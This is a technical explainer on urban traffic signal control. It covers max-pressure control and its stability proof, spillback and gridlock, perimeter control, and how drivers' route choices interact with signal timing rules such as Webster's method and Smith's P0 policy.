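Lucerne tried a version of self-control at two neighbouring intersections in January 2020 and ran it for one week and the old control for the next. According to Stadt Luzern's *Praxistest Selbst-Steuerung* (2020), the average wait for cars fell from 35 to 29 seconds at one intersection and from 37 to 23 at the other. Buses waited less at both. Pedestrians' average wait fell from 31 to 22 seconds at the first intersection but barely changed at the second. The city kept the new system. The trial was short, and because the old signals weren't unstable,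 it tested everyday efficiency more than the ability to prevent runaway queues.

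## Max-pressure control: a local rule that serves the whole network

Lämmer and Helbing's safeguard prevents runaway queues, but it needs the average arrival rate on each road. Max-pressure control, or backpressure, needs neither arrival rates nor a central computer. Each signal chooses its phase based on the queues on the roads into and out of its intersection. In a standard queueing model, this keeps queues bounded across the whole network whenever any controller could, which makes max-pressure the main counterexample to the idea that local control must harm the network.

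### From radio networks to roads

The rule comes from packet radio networks, in which each device passes data on to the next. Nearby transmissions can interfere, so only certain sets of links can be active at once. In *Stability Properties of Constrained Queueing Systems and Scheduling Policies for Maximum Throughput*, Tassiulas and Ephremides (1992) proposed a policy for choosing among these sets that favours links where much more data is waiting at the sender than at the receiver. They proved that it keeps the network stable at every combination of arrival rates that any other policy could handle.

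Al Asif and colleagues trace how the idea reached traffic signals. In 2005, Dai and Lin extended it to a broad class of processing networks and introduced "maximum pressure" policies. Wongpiromsarn, Uthaicharoenpong and colleagues adapted it to traffic signals in *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012), and Pravin Varaiya did so independently in work published in 2013.

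The adaptation required a new proof because the radio policy also chooses each packet's route, whereas drivers choose their own, and because a signal cannot set the flow of each stream once the light is green. But the computation is easier on roads. Le, Kovács and colleagues (2013) note in *Decentralized Signal Control for Urban Road Networks* that backpressure can require a prohibitive amount of computation in wireless networks. Traffic movements conflict only within an intersection, which typically has fewer than ten phases, so each controller can check every phase.

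### Choosing a phase

At each decision, the controller first gives every movement a weight, which is the movement's pressure:

weight = vehicles waiting for the movement − vehicles queueing on the road ahead

It then multiplies each weight by the movement's saturation flow and adds up the results for all movements in a phase. This total is the phase pressure, and the phase with the highest pressure gets the green light.

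Suppose phases A and B serve one movement each and have equal saturation flows. Phase A has 10 vehicles waiting and 8 on the road ahead, while phase B has 6 waiting and 1 ahead. A signal that serves the longest queue picks A, but max-pressure control picks B because 6 − 1 = 5 is more than 10 − 8 = 2. If A had three lanes and B only one, A's saturation flow would be three times B's, and max-pressure control would pick A because 3 × 2 = 6 is more than 5.

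Max-pressure control treats a road out of the network as having no queue. In the earlier example, a signal could release ten vehicles towards a congested neighbour or eight out of the network. With equal saturation flows, max-pressure control releases the eight whenever the neighbour's queue is longer than two vehicles.

The road ahead often has several queues, one for each direction. *Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing* (Levin, 2023) describes Varaiya's version of the rule, which multiplies each queue by its turning ratio. For example, 12 vehicles may be waiting to enter a road where 8 are waiting to go straight and 4 to turn left. If three quarters of drivers on that road go straight, the weight is 12 − (0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4) = 5.

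Each signal decides locally, but it needs to know the queues on its outgoing roads. These are its neighbours' incoming queues, so the neighbours have to share their counts or the signal needs its own detectors there. It needs no data from further away, and adding another signal elsewhere in the network does not change its rule.

Applied literally, the rule selects an all-red light when every movement has a longer queue ahead than behind, because all the weights are then negative and stopping everyone gives the highest pressure. Levin points out that designers can prevent this by letting the controller choose only from the normal phases.

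### Feasible demand and maximum stability

A demand is feasible if some mixture of the permitted phases gives every movement more capacity than it needs:

average flow of the movement < saturation flow × share of time with a green light

The average flow depends on the turning ratios and on how many vehicles enter at the edges of the network. Levin gives the example of two conflicting movements that can each discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour. If 1,000 vehicles an hour need one movement and 700 need the other, the movements require 56% and 39% of the time, so the demand is feasible. If the two flows add up to more than 1,800, no controller can serve them.

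The network is stable if the average number of vehicles in it stays below some finite limit in the long run. A controller has maximum stability if it keeps the network stable for every feasible demand. Vehicles then leave, on average, as fast as they enter, so researchers also call this property throughput optimality. Levin warns that when demand is too high for any controller to keep the network stable, a controller with maximum stability may not discharge as many vehicles as possible.

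A fixed plan can also serve any feasible demand if it has the right green times, but engineers must know the demand to calculate them. Max-pressure control achieves the same throughput without this information, and still does so if demand shifts to a different feasible level.

### Why the local choices add up

The proof measures congestion by the sum of the squared queues. A queue of 20 vehicles contributes 400 to this sum, while two queues of 10 contribute only 200. Moving vehicles from a long queue to a short one therefore reduces the sum, even though the number of vehicles stays the same. In the example with phases A and B, suppose a green light moves two vehicles:

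| Choice | Queues (A waiting, A ahead, B waiting, B ahead) | Total vehicles | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10, 8, 6, 1 | 25 | 201 |
| Green for A | 8, 10, 6, 1 | 25 | 201 |
| Green for B | 10, 8, 4, 3 | 25 | 189 |

The next step is to work out how the sum changes in general. For a single queue of length q, the change over one time step is

change in q² = 2q × (arrivals − departures) + (arrivals − departures)²

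Only a limited number of vehicles can arrive or depart in one step, so the last term has an upper limit however long the queue is. Let K be the total of these limits over all queues. Arrivals consist of vehicles from upstream signals and vehicles entering from outside, which average λ per step. The expected change in the sum of squares is then at most

K + 2 × Σ qλ − 2 × Σ q × (departures − arrivals from upstream)

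The signals' choices affect only the last sum. A vehicle that moves from queue a to queue b appears in it twice. Its departure adds the length of queue a, and its arrival subtracts the length of queue b. Its net contribution is the difference between the two queues, which is the pressure of its movement. Grouping the movements by intersection gives

Σ q × (departures − arrivals from upstream) = phase pressure at intersection 1 + phase pressure at intersection 2 + …

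Each movement belongs to exactly one intersection, and the phase at one intersection does not restrict the phases available at another, so choosing the phase with the largest pressure at each intersection separately gives the largest possible total. Even a central computer with perfect forecasts of all future traffic could not increase this total.

The calculation also explains why Varaiya's version includes turning ratios; Levin remarks that the reason is not clear from intuition alone. A vehicle entering a road joins each of its queues with a probability equal to that queue's turning ratio, so the expected amount to subtract is the average of the queues, weighted by their turning ratios.

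The rest of the proof compares max-pressure control with a controller that nobody has to build. If demand is feasible with some capacity to spare, there is a random mixture of phases that removes more vehicles from each queue than it adds from upstream, by an average of λ + ε per step. Here ε is the spare capacity. Max-pressure control makes the sum of phase pressures at least as large as this mixture does, so

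expected change in the sum of squares ≤ K − 2ε × total queue

When the total queue is longer than K/2ε, the sum of squares is therefore expected to fall. Because the sum cannot go below zero, its average change over a long period cannot be negative. This is possible only if the average total queue is at most K/2ε.

Because the rule subtracts the queue ahead, each signal's choice accounts for the congestion it passes on. This aligns the choice with the network-wide goal if that goal is to reduce the sum of squared queues over the next step, but the choice does not necessarily minimise travel time.

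The split is also approximate. The change in a queue during one step depends on both the signal that feeds it and the signal that empties it, and the proof puts this interaction into K. K is small compared with the other terms when queues are long, but it can dominate when they are short, so the theorem gives little information about performance in light traffic.

The same constant can include the effect of small measurement errors. Le and colleagues let queue counts be off by a limited number of vehicles and have each signal estimate its turning ratios from simple measurements. They prove that the queues stay bounded as long as the estimates are right on average.

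### What the theorem means for the unstable network

Lämmer's two-intersection network closely fits the theorem's assumptions, and a fixed plan can serve its demand with time to spare, so the demand is feasible. Max-pressure control therefore keeps the queues bounded at the inflows that made the clearing policy unstable.

After 13 seconds, the two rules choose different phases at East. Seven vehicles there are waiting to turn left out of the network and four are waiting to enter it, while West has no turning queue. With saturation flow measured in lanes, the turning phase has a pressure of 7 × 1 = 7, and the entry phase has a pressure of (4 − 0) × 2 = 8. Max-pressure control would therefore give entering traffic a green light, and West would soon have turning vehicles to serve. The clearing policy keeps serving East's turning queue for another 32 seconds while West runs short of vehicles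 to serve.

Subtracting the downstream queues doesn't affect that decision, because West's turning queue is empty. East switches because the rule compares the queues again at every decision and doesn't have to clear one before serving another. The subtraction would matter later, if a long turning queue built up at West and East had to avoid adding to it.

The clearing policy, not local control as such, therefore caused the instability. Lämmer and Helbing's self-control also stabilised this network in simulation. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues accept the method's stability guarantee, but Le and colleagues consider the supporting arguments heuristic and write that a formal proof is still missing.

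Max-pressure control also avoids a failure that can occur at a single intersection. Suppose four movements each receive 800 vehicles an hour and have a saturation flow of 1,800. The permitted phases are movements 1 and 2 together, 3 and 4 together, or 2 and 4 together. Alternating equally between the first two phases gives each movement a capacity of 900 vehicles an hour, which is enough to serve its demand.

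Now suppose the signal always serves movements 2 and 4 when both have vehicles waiting, perhaps because they carry buses. Movements 1 and 3 cannot share a phase and together need 89% of the time. If the priority phase takes more than 11%, queue 1 or queue 3 (or both) grows without limit, even though the signal never wastes a green light. Under max-pressure control with clear roads ahead, the phase for 1 and 2 has higher pressure than the phase for 2 and 4 as soon as queue 1 is longer than queue 4.

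### Assumptions behind the guarantee

In the model, every road has unlimited room for queues. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues admit this is unrealistic but expect the rule to work well where roads can hold reasonably long queues. The original guarantee no longer applies when roads fill up. The theorem also assumes fixed turning ratios, so it does not cover drivers who change their route in response to the signals.

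Separate queues for each turn are hard to measure because, on most roads, vehicles going in different directions share lanes until shortly before the intersection. A camera can count them but cannot tell where they are going. The rule by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues uses only the total number of vehicles on each road, but its proof assumes that there are always enough vehicles for whichever movement gets a green light. When that assumption fails, the rule can waste green time. For example, if 20 vehicles on a road all want to turn left, the phase for going straight may still have a high pressure, even though no vehicle on that road would use its green light.

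*Back-pressure traffic signal control with unknown routing rates* (Gregoire, Frazzoli and colleagues, 2014) uses detectors at the stop line to reduce this problem. Its rule sets a movement's weight by multiplying the difference in total queues by a number between zero and one. That number is lower when too few vehicles are waiting to use the whole green light, and the weight is zero when none are waiting. In simulations on a 21-by-21 grid, the rule kept queues bounded for a significant part of the feasible demands. Gregoire and colleagues could not prove how large that part is in general, so the rule has a weaker guarantee, though its data requirements are more practical.

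The basic theorem also assumes that no time is lost in changing phase. If a signal decides every 20 seconds and loses five seconds with each change, switching at every decision wastes a quarter of its capacity. A clearing policy switches less often as queues grow, but max-pressure control may not, because two phases with nearly equal pressure can keep alternating however long their queues are.

Le and colleagues address lost time with a version that runs every phase once in each fixed cycle. It divides the available green time as follows:

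share of green time for a phase = exp(η × its pressure) ÷ Σ exp(η × pressure of each phase)

The parameter η determines how strongly the signal favours the phase with the highest pressure. When η is close to zero, all phases get nearly equal time. In the earlier example, with pressures of 2 and 5, an η of 0.5 splits 80 seconds into about 15 for phase A and about 65 for phase B. Le and colleagues prove that this version keeps queues bounded for every demand that is feasible after subtracting the lost time.

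The cycle makes the order of phases predictable, but the formula can make a green light too short to be useful. If the pressures differ by 20 and η is still 0.5, the lower-pressure phase gets about four thousandths of a second. A real controller would need a minimum green time, which reduces the range of demands it can serve. Levin notes this effect in a later version that must run each phase at least once per cycle.

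The model also assumes that a vehicle released in one time step can leave the next intersection in the following step. Al Asif and colleagues explain that the step should therefore equal the time needed to drive along an empty link. In light traffic, a step of this length can make green times unnecessarily long. Levin suggests dividing long roads into several links, with an imaginary signal between them that is always green.

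### Bounded queues can still mean long waits

Maximum stability limits the average number of vehicles in the network, but the limit may be very high. The limit is K/2ε, which doubles when the spare capacity is halved, and K grows with the number of queues. Two controllers can both have maximum stability and still cause very different delays.

Gregoire and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the controller multiplies each queue by a fixed positive weight, which can differ between queues. An operator could, for example, give bus lanes more weight. Others have combined max-pressure control with reinforcement learning to reduce delay, or used pressure as a training reward.

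The guarantee doesn't protect individual drivers from long waits either. Suppose a three-lane main road always has about ten vehicles on it, a side street has one lane, and the roads ahead are clear. The main road's pressure is 10 × 3 = 30, so the side street gets a green light only when more than 30 vehicles are waiting. If 180 vehicles an hour arrive on the side street, that takes about ten minutes. A growing queue does eventually get a green light, unlike under Lämmer and Helbing's optimisation rule alone. But if only one driver is waiting and nobody else arrives, the wait can last as long as the main road stays busy. Levin warns that drivers may think the signal is broken and run the red light.

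The theorem also doesn't guarantee green waves. Each signal responds to current queues and isn't timed so that a group of vehicles meets one green light after another. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues left both fairness and green waves to future work. They also noted that an irregular order of phases may slow drivers' reactions, because drivers cannot predict when their turn will come.

Simulations give a better idea of everyday performance. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues compared their rule with SCATS, which Singapore was using at the time, on traffic data from a junction in the city. With room for 100 vehicles on each link, their rule could handle 1.3 times the current traffic, while their simulated SCATS could handle only 0.9 times. The real SCATS was already handling the current traffic at that junction, so the simulated SCATS was probably a poor imitation or the 100-vehicle limit was too strict.

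They also simulated a network of 14 signals in which roads could fill up. Under max-pressure control, the longest queue was about a third as long as under SCATS. Spillback persisted throughout the simulation, though it was worse under SCATS. This is encouraging evidence that the rule can work outside its original assumptions, but it covers only one network and one level of demand.

Le and colleagues found that both the basic rule and their cyclic version had higher throughput than other local rules when each used its best settings. Results varied widely with the cycle length and the time between decisions, so a badly tuned max-pressure controller could lose its advantage.

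Levin lists 17 comparisons of max-pressure control with other methods in realistic simulations. Fourteen found an improvement, most often in delay or queue length. These include all eight studies that compared max-pressure control only with fixed timing. The three that found no improvement compared it with stronger alternatives, such as centralised control or signals that coordinate with each other while responding to detected vehicles.

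## When roads fill up: spillback, gridlock and finite storage

The stability guarantee for max-pressure control assumes that every road has unlimited room. In the SUMO simulator's default settings, a stationary car takes up 7.5 metres including the gap in front of it, so one lane of a 300-metre road holds 40 cars. Once the lane is full, the upstream signal can send cars into it only as fast as the next signal lets them out.

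### From one full link to gridlock

Suppose 900 vehicles an hour enter a lane that holds 40 vehicles, and 600 an hour leave it. The queue grows by five vehicles a minute, so the lane fills in eight minutes if it starts empty. From then on only 600 vehicles an hour can enter, and the other 300 wait on the links upstream, which fill up in turn.

A full link also delays drivers who are going elsewhere. In a shared lane, one driver waiting to enter the full link holds up everyone behind. In a simulation by Al Asif and colleagues, the first vehicle in a left-turn queue was heading for a jammed lane and blocked the vehicles behind it, although the other lanes of the next road had space. Vehicles that enter an intersection and cannot leave it also block cross traffic. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Link-Based Multimodal Traffic Dynamics Model in Continuous-Time Framework* that earlier models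 of the kind they extend overlook this effect. Such models probably understate how fast congestion spreads.

Four one-way links around a city block gridlock when all four are full and the driver at the front of each wants to continue around the block. Each driver needs a space that opens only when the next link moves, so changing the lights doesn't help. The loop clears if a driver at the front turns off it, but the drivers who plan to turn off may be stuck further back. Gridlock is much easier to prevent than to clear, because one free space in the loop lets a vehicle advance and open a space behind it.

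### Why output can fall as more vehicles enter

Traffic engineers describe the same effect for a whole district with a curve called the macroscopic fundamental diagram, which plots the total distance vehicles travel per hour against the number of vehicles in the district. The distance rises up to a critical number of vehicles and then falls, because queues block intersections and waste green time. Tsitsokas, Kouvelas and Geroliminis (2022), in *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks*, trace the idea to Godfrey in 1969. Daganzo gave it a theoretical basis in 2007, and Geroliminis and Daganzo confirmed it a year later with traffic data from Yokohama.

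If the average trip length stays the same, the rate at which vehicles finish their trips follows the same curve. Suppose 90 vehicles enter the district each minute, and 100 a minute finish their trips when it holds 5,000 vehicles but only 80 when it holds 7,000. Starting from 5,000, the number of vehicles falls by ten a minute. Starting from 7,000, the same inflow makes it rise by ten a minute, which reduces the exits further and moves the district towards gridlock.

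Between these two points, each extra vehicle lowers the exit rate by an average of 0.01 vehicles a minute. If it stays for an hour, it keeps about 0.6 other vehicles from finishing their trips. A signal at the edge of the district cannot detect this externality from its own queues or its neighbours'.

In Daganzo's 2007 model, holding vehicles outside a crowded district can shorten travel even for the drivers who have to wait. This follows from the earlier result that total travel time depends only on when vehicles exit. In the example, keeping the district at 5,000 vehicles lets 100 a minute finish their trips instead of 80. If drivers finish in the order they arrived, all of them finish sooner. Real trips don't keep to this order, so some drivers may still be worse off.

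The curve is reliable only where congestion is fairly even. A district with a few jammed streets and many empty ones can have much less flow than the curve predicts. For the same number of vehicles, flow is also often lower while a network empties than while it fills.

### How max-pressure control wastes green time

Gregoire, Qian and colleagues (2013), in *Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control*, examined how limited room on links affects max-pressure control. They used a version of the rule that compares the total number of vehicles on each link and counts negative pressures as zero.

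Suppose a signal chooses between two phases with equal saturation flows:

| | Phase A | Phase B |
|---|---|---|
| Link with waiting vehicles | 40 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Link ahead | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Pressure from vehicle counts | 40 − 20 = 20 | 12 − 15 = −3, counted as 0 |
| Pressure from shares of capacity | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, counted as 0 | 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 |

When pressure is based on vehicle counts, the signal picks phase A and no vehicles move, although phase B would have released some. Vehicles keep arriving on A's link, so its pressure rises, while B's link holds only 20 vehicles, so its pressure can never exceed 20. The signal therefore keeps choosing A until the link ahead has space. Meanwhile, both queues can spill back.

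The error arises because the count on a full link stops at the link's capacity, however many more drivers are trying to enter. It occurs only when links also differ in capacity. If every link had room for 20 vehicles, no queue could be longer than the one on a full link ahead, so this version of the rule would never give a blocked movement positive pressure.

Gregoire and colleagues call a controller work-conserving if it moves at least one vehicle whenever some phase could do so. They prove that the plain rule is not work-conserving and give an example in which it leads to a deadlock and three queues grow forever.

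Dividing each count by the link's capacity solves the problem in the example by making the signal pick phase B. The general proof starts from the fact that every full link has a pressure of one, the maximum, so a movement into a full link never has positive pressure. A movement with no vehicles waiting also counts as zero. A phase that cannot move any vehicles therefore scores zero, and the controller never picks it when another phase has a positive score. If all phases score zero, the controller must break the tie in favour of one that can move a vehicle.

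### Repairs and their guarantees

Simple division by capacity has a drawback in light traffic. One vehicle adds 0.05 to the pressure of a link with room for 20 but only 0.0125 to that of a link with room for 80, so short links get priority when nothing is close to full. Gregoire and colleagues therefore use a convex function, which means that each additional vehicle adds more pressure than the one before:

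pressure = min(1, [Q/C∞ + (2 − C/C∞)(Q/C)ᵐ] ÷ [1 + (Q/C)ᵐ⁻¹])

Q is the number of vehicles on the link and C is its capacity. The constant C∞ is larger than any link's capacity and sets the curve's slope when a link is nearly empty, while m controls where the curve starts to bend. With the values from the paper's simulations, m = 2 and C∞ = 200, the half-full link in the example has a pressure of 0.4 and the full one has a pressure of 1. A lone vehicle on the short link adds about 1.8 times as much pressure as one on the long link, instead of four times.

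This rule was tested in SUMO on a network of one-lane and two-lane roads during a morning peak, with most homes in the north and most jobs in the south. With a city population of 27,000, it performed about as well as plain max-pressure control. It did better at 33,000 and 39,000, and at 39,000 the average time in the network kept climbing under plain max-pressure control. At one intersection, plain max-pressure control kept giving green to a left turn into a full one-lane road, holding back vehicles that could have gone straight.

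Work conservation is a weak guarantee, however. It rules out a completely wasted green light, but a signal can satisfy it while releasing one vehicle when another phase could release ten. Gregoire and colleagues recover the original stability theorem only as capacities become very large, and nobody has proved it for their rule when links have limited room.

In 2014, Xiao and colleagues proposed a "pressure releasing policy" with a stability proof that accounts for the limited room on roads. According to Liu and Gayah (2022), in *A Novel Max Pressure Algorithm Based on Traffic Delay*, the proof covers a smaller range of demands than the original theorem. Each signal also needs to know the queues on the links where traffic enters the network, so the rule is no longer purely local.

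Another approach, proposed by Li and Jabari (2018) in *Position weighted backpressure intersection control for urban networks*, gives more weight to vehicles close to the intersection. On the link approaching the intersection, a vehicle at the stop line counts fully and one at the far end counts for almost nothing. On the link beyond it, a vehicle at the entrance counts most, because it is the most likely to block traffic. For example, 20 stationary vehicles count as 15 if they are in the first half of that link and as five if they are in the second half, whereas a plain count would be 20 in both cases.

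Li and Jabari's model limits the room on links inside the network but sets no limit on queues at its edges. They prove that the edge queues stay bounded for every feasible demand, a much stronger result than work conservation. In their simulations, the rule also recovered better than the alternatives after demand had exceeded capacity. However, the controller needs the traffic density along the whole of every link. A 2025 version by Xu and colleagues estimates these densities from two detectors per link, using a standard model of how stop-and-go waves move through traffic. Al Asif and colleagues report that this version keeps the stability guarantee and performs almost as well, with somewhat more computation.

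In Al Asif and colleagues' own comparison of six max-pressure rules on a grid of 64 intersections, the position-weighted rule had the lowest delay in most tests. Plain and capacity-normalised pressure performed almost identically. This is expected on a grid whose internal links are all equally long, because dividing every count by the same capacity doesn't change which phase has the highest pressure. The test also provides little evidence about spillback, because traffic used only 56% of each intersection's capacity and all six rules included an extra instruction to ignore any movement into a full link.

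The controller in *Real-time decentralized traffic signal control for congested urban networks considering queue spillbacks* (Noaeen, Mohajerpoor and colleagues, 2021) picks the phase that would release the most vehicles per second, rather than using pressure. For each possible phase, it calculates how long all the movements could discharge together at saturation flow, given their queues and the room ahead. The rate also accounts for the time lost in changing phase. Suppose two movements each release one vehicle every two seconds and have enough vehicles for 20 seconds of green. With four seconds of lost time, the phase releases 20 vehicles in 24 seconds, or 0.83 per second. If one of the roads ahead has room for only three vehicles, the green shrinks to six seconds and the rate falls to 0.6 per second, so the controller may choose another phase.

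The controllers tested by Noaeen and colleagues don't negotiate or share their decisions, but each needs data on the queues on its outgoing links, as max-pressure control does. At an isolated intersection with unlimited space downstream, the method reduced travel time by 23% compared with actuated signals. It also outperformed fixed-time and actuated control on a five-by-five grid, but the researchers did not compare it with max-pressure control.

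Their stability theorem is informative only about the links where traffic enters the network. It requires the average number of vehicles on each link to stay within the link's capacity, which is true of any link inside the network, even in gridlock. For the entry links, the proof assumes that releasing the most vehicles at every decision also releases the most over the whole period. Another theorem in the same paper shows that this is true only under certain conditions, roughly when all phases have similar total saturation flows.

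### Limiting the number of vehicles that enter

None of these rules can add road space. If all the links around an intersection are nearly full, their normalised pressures are close to zero and the choice of phase hardly matters. Gregoire and colleagues accept that congestion will eventually spread through the network if demand stays above capacity.

Perimeter control, or gating, instead limits how many vehicles enter a crowded district. Signals on its boundary shorten the green for incoming traffic when the number of vehicles inside approaches the critical number. Tsitsokas and colleagues use a regulator that, for a single district, works like this:

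new green = previous green − a × (vehicles now − vehicles one interval ago) − b × (vehicles now − target)

The first correction depends on how much the number of vehicles has grown, and the second on how far that number is from the target. With a target of 9,200 vehicles and illustrative values of 0.01 seconds for a and 0.005 seconds for b, a rise from 9,300 to 9,500 vehicles shortens the green by 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 seconds. The regulator must stay off in light traffic, because it would otherwise lengthen the green to fill the district up to its target.

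Tsitsokas and colleagues tested perimeter control and max-pressure control in a model of central Barcelona with 1,570 links and 565 signalised intersections. They divided the network into three districts and adjusted the boundary signals every 90 seconds. Their max-pressure rule divided each queue by its link's capacity and shared out the green time within a fixed cycle. The simulation blocked vehicles from entering links that were nearly full. It included about 251,000 trips at medium demand and 316,000 at high demand, when most drivers were heading for the centre.

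The table shows the change in total travel time compared with fixed signal plans, including time spent waiting to enter the network:

| Control | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure at all eligible intersections | −10.6% | −0.2% |
| Max-pressure at a selected 25% | −18.8% | −3.4% |
| Perimeter control alone | −0.5% | −7.6% |
| Perimeter control and max-pressure at all eligible intersections | −17.2% | −16.3% |
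| Perimeter control and max-pressure at a selected 25% | −16.6% | −15.6% |

At high demand, using max-pressure control everywhere achieved almost nothing. It moved vehicles better locally and raised the network's peak flow by about 6.5%, but it also let more vehicles in. This helped push the network past its critical number of vehicles, and flow then dropped by around 27%.

Adding perimeter control prevented this. Together, the two methods saved about twice the sum of what each saved alone, presumably because max-pressure control works well only while there is space for vehicles to move into. Average time per trip fell from about 92 minutes with fixed plans to about 77. However, queues grew on some of the links leading to the boundary signals.

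The results for selected intersections also suggest that local improvements don't simply add up. At medium demand, controlling a quarter of the intersections saved more time than controlling all of them. But Tsitsokas and colleagues chose these intersections with a formula tuned on the same simulated demand, and they had to retune it for high demand. When they chose a quarter at random, the median saving at medium demand was only 5.3%. They also tuned the regulator by trial and error and assumed perfect traffic measurements, so a real city should expect smaller gains.

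Perimeter control needs a count of the vehicles in the whole district, which no single intersection can provide. Al Asif and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Liu and Gayah that builds this count into the max-pressure rule. When the district is too full, every signal on its boundary subtracts a penalty from the pressure of movements that lead inside. Each signal still chooses its own phase, but its choice reflects congestion well beyond the next link. The method keeps the maximum stability guarantee if the penalty has an upper limit, but a long enough queue outside the district can then always outweigh the penalty.

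### Learned signals on full roads

In these studies, the evidence of gridlock comes from fixed plans and hand-written rules. For example, in the Barcelona model with 316,000 trips and fixed plans, many intersections had incoming links that were almost full throughout the two-hour peak. The evidence on learned signals with local rewards is about spillback, which is less severe.

*Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports one such failure, in which a queue grew beyond the area the agent could observe and the agent failed to learn how valuable a green light for that queue would be. If the sensors cover 10 vehicles and the queue has 30, a green light that releases 10 leaves 20, but the measured queue is still 10, so the reward doesn't improve. Max-pressure control makes a similar error when the count on a full link stops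 rising. In the paper's example, the reward was a bad measure of the agent's own traffic, so the failure doesn't show that the agent gained by making traffic worse for its neighbours.

Even an agent with perfect sensors could have trouble learning to prevent gridlock. If one link takes eight minutes to fill, a loop of several may take much longer, and an agent that effectively looks about eight minutes ahead gives little weight to the resulting gridlock. Zhang and colleagues, who studied two signals with spillback, add that a blocked link makes the outcome of one agent's action depend on its neighbour's traffic. An agent that observes only its own intersection cannot tell when this is happening.

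*Congested Urban Networks Tend to Be Insensitive to Signal Settings (2020)* argues that, if drivers don't adapt, the reward would have to account for local gridlock and the agent would have to observe how far it extends. The agent might also need to learn where trips start and end, because gridlock becomes more likely with more origins and destinations nearby.

Rezaali and colleagues found that under their heaviest demand pattern, learned control that combined information from a whole region performed far better than versions that used information from a smaller area. They attribute this to congestion and spillback that spanned several intersections. In one of their lighter traffic patterns, a version that used information from only one intersection away did best.

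## When drivers change route in response to the signals

So far we have assumed, as the stability theorem for max-pressure control does, that drivers keep to their routes whatever the signals do. But commuters who meet a long queue one morning may take another road the next. *Traffic control and route-choice; a simple example* (Smith, 1979) gives an example in which Webster's method, a standard way of setting signals, severely reduces the traffic a network can carry once drivers choose their own routes.

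### A narrow short road and a wide long one

Smith (2009), in *Intelligent Control of Urban Road Networks*, explains the problem with one origin, one destination and two roads that meet at a signal. One road is short and narrow. The other is longer but has twice the saturation flow. In a set of lecture slides, Smith, Iryo and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical queueing, dynamical route choice, responsive traffic control and control systems*, use saturation flows of one and two vehicles a second. Only one road can have a green light at a time, so, ignoring the time lost in changing phase,

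capacity = 1 × narrow road's share of green + 2 × wide road's share of green

An even split can serve 1.5 vehicles a second, and giving all the green to the wide road can serve two.

Webster's 1958 method takes the current flows as given. It divides the green time so that both roads use the same percentage of their capacity, giving each road a share proportional to its flow divided by its saturation flow. Meanwhile, drivers gradually switch to quicker routes. They stop when all the routes in use take equally long and no unused route is quicker, which traffic engineers call a Wardrop equilibrium, or route equilibrium.

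Suppose 0.9 vehicles a second make the trip. The table shows the green times from Webster's method for three ways of dividing this traffic between the roads. The delays come from the part of Webster's delay formula that accounts for random arrivals:

delay = 0.45 × flow ÷ [capacity × (capacity − flow)]

| Flow, narrow road | Flow, wide road | Green, narrow road | Green, wide road | Delay, narrow road | Delay, wide road |
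|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 80% | 20% | 1.7 s | 3.4 s |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 91% | 9% | 2.3 s | 11.7 s |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 97% | 3% | 3.2 s | 55.1 s |

The wide road carries less traffic but has the longer delay, so drivers leave it. The signal then cuts the wide road's green time, the delay there rises, and more drivers leave. Eventually the narrow road has all the traffic and all the green time. This leaves the intersection with a capacity of one vehicle a second, half of what it could serve.

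Smith makes the same argument about a signal that minimises total delay. At a route equilibrium, the delay at the signal must be longer on the narrow road, to make up for the shorter drive. If most drivers also use that road, giving it more green reduces total delay for the current traffic. Some drivers then switch to it, and the signal gives it more green again for the same reason. Delays grow as drivers switch, even though each adjustment would reduce total delay if they kept to their routes.

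The problem arises because the signal evaluates each timing using the traffic it already has. A reward shared with other intersections wouldn't solve this, because the network has only one signal, so it has no neighbouring signals to harm.

In the worst case, capacity halves. This requires most drivers to start on the narrow road, which is plausible because that route is shorter and so quicker in light traffic. It also requires a signal that can take away all of the wide road's green time. If the wide road were guaranteed 20% of the green time, capacity would be at least 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 vehicles a second.

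Another of Smith's examples shows that the feedback doesn't always pick the worse road. Two identical roads meet at a signal that follows Webster's rule. In light traffic, an even split is stable, because a road that gains traffic becomes slower to drive along. It stops being stable when total flow exceeds

s − 4B/(As)

Here s is the saturation flow of each road, B is 0.45, and A is the increase in driving time per additional unit of flow. With illustrative values of 30 vehicles a minute for s and 0.01 for A, the limit is 24 vehicles a minute. Above this limit, a small imbalance grows until one road has all the traffic and all the green. No capacity is lost, since the roads are equally wide.

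### How P0 moves drivers to the wide road

Smith's alternative, the P0 policy, multiplies each road's saturation flow by the delay per vehicle at the signal. It shifts green towards the road with the higher product until the two are equal:

s₁d₁ = s₂d₂

In the two-road network, the delay on the narrow road must therefore be twice the delay on the wide one. Suppose the wide road takes 60 seconds longer to drive, excluding delay. At a route equilibrium, the narrow road's delay must then be 60 seconds longer than the wide road's. Both conditions hold only if the delay is 120 seconds on the narrow road and 60 seconds on the wide one.

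Smith, Iryo and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-queue traffic control, using green-times and prices together*, give formulas for the green times and flows at this equilibrium. In their model, a queue forms only on a road that uses all its green time, and the delay is the queue divided by the road's capacity. The results for three levels of demand, in vehicles per second, are:

| Demand | Green, narrow road | Green, wide road | Flow, narrow road | Flow, wide road | Queue, narrow road | Queue, wide road |
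|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 80% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 96 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1.8 | 20% | 80% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 24 | 96 |

As demand rises, traffic moves to the wide road, and the signal can serve any demand up to two vehicles a second.

P0 is as local as the rules it replaces, but it weights delay differently. A signal that minimises total delay weights each road's delay by how many vehicles use the road now. P0 weights it by the saturation flow, which reflects how many vehicles the road could carry. If both roads have a delay of 60 seconds, the weighted delays are 60 for the narrow road and 120 for the wide one, so the wide road gets more green even if hardly anyone is using it. Its delay then falls, which attracts drivers.

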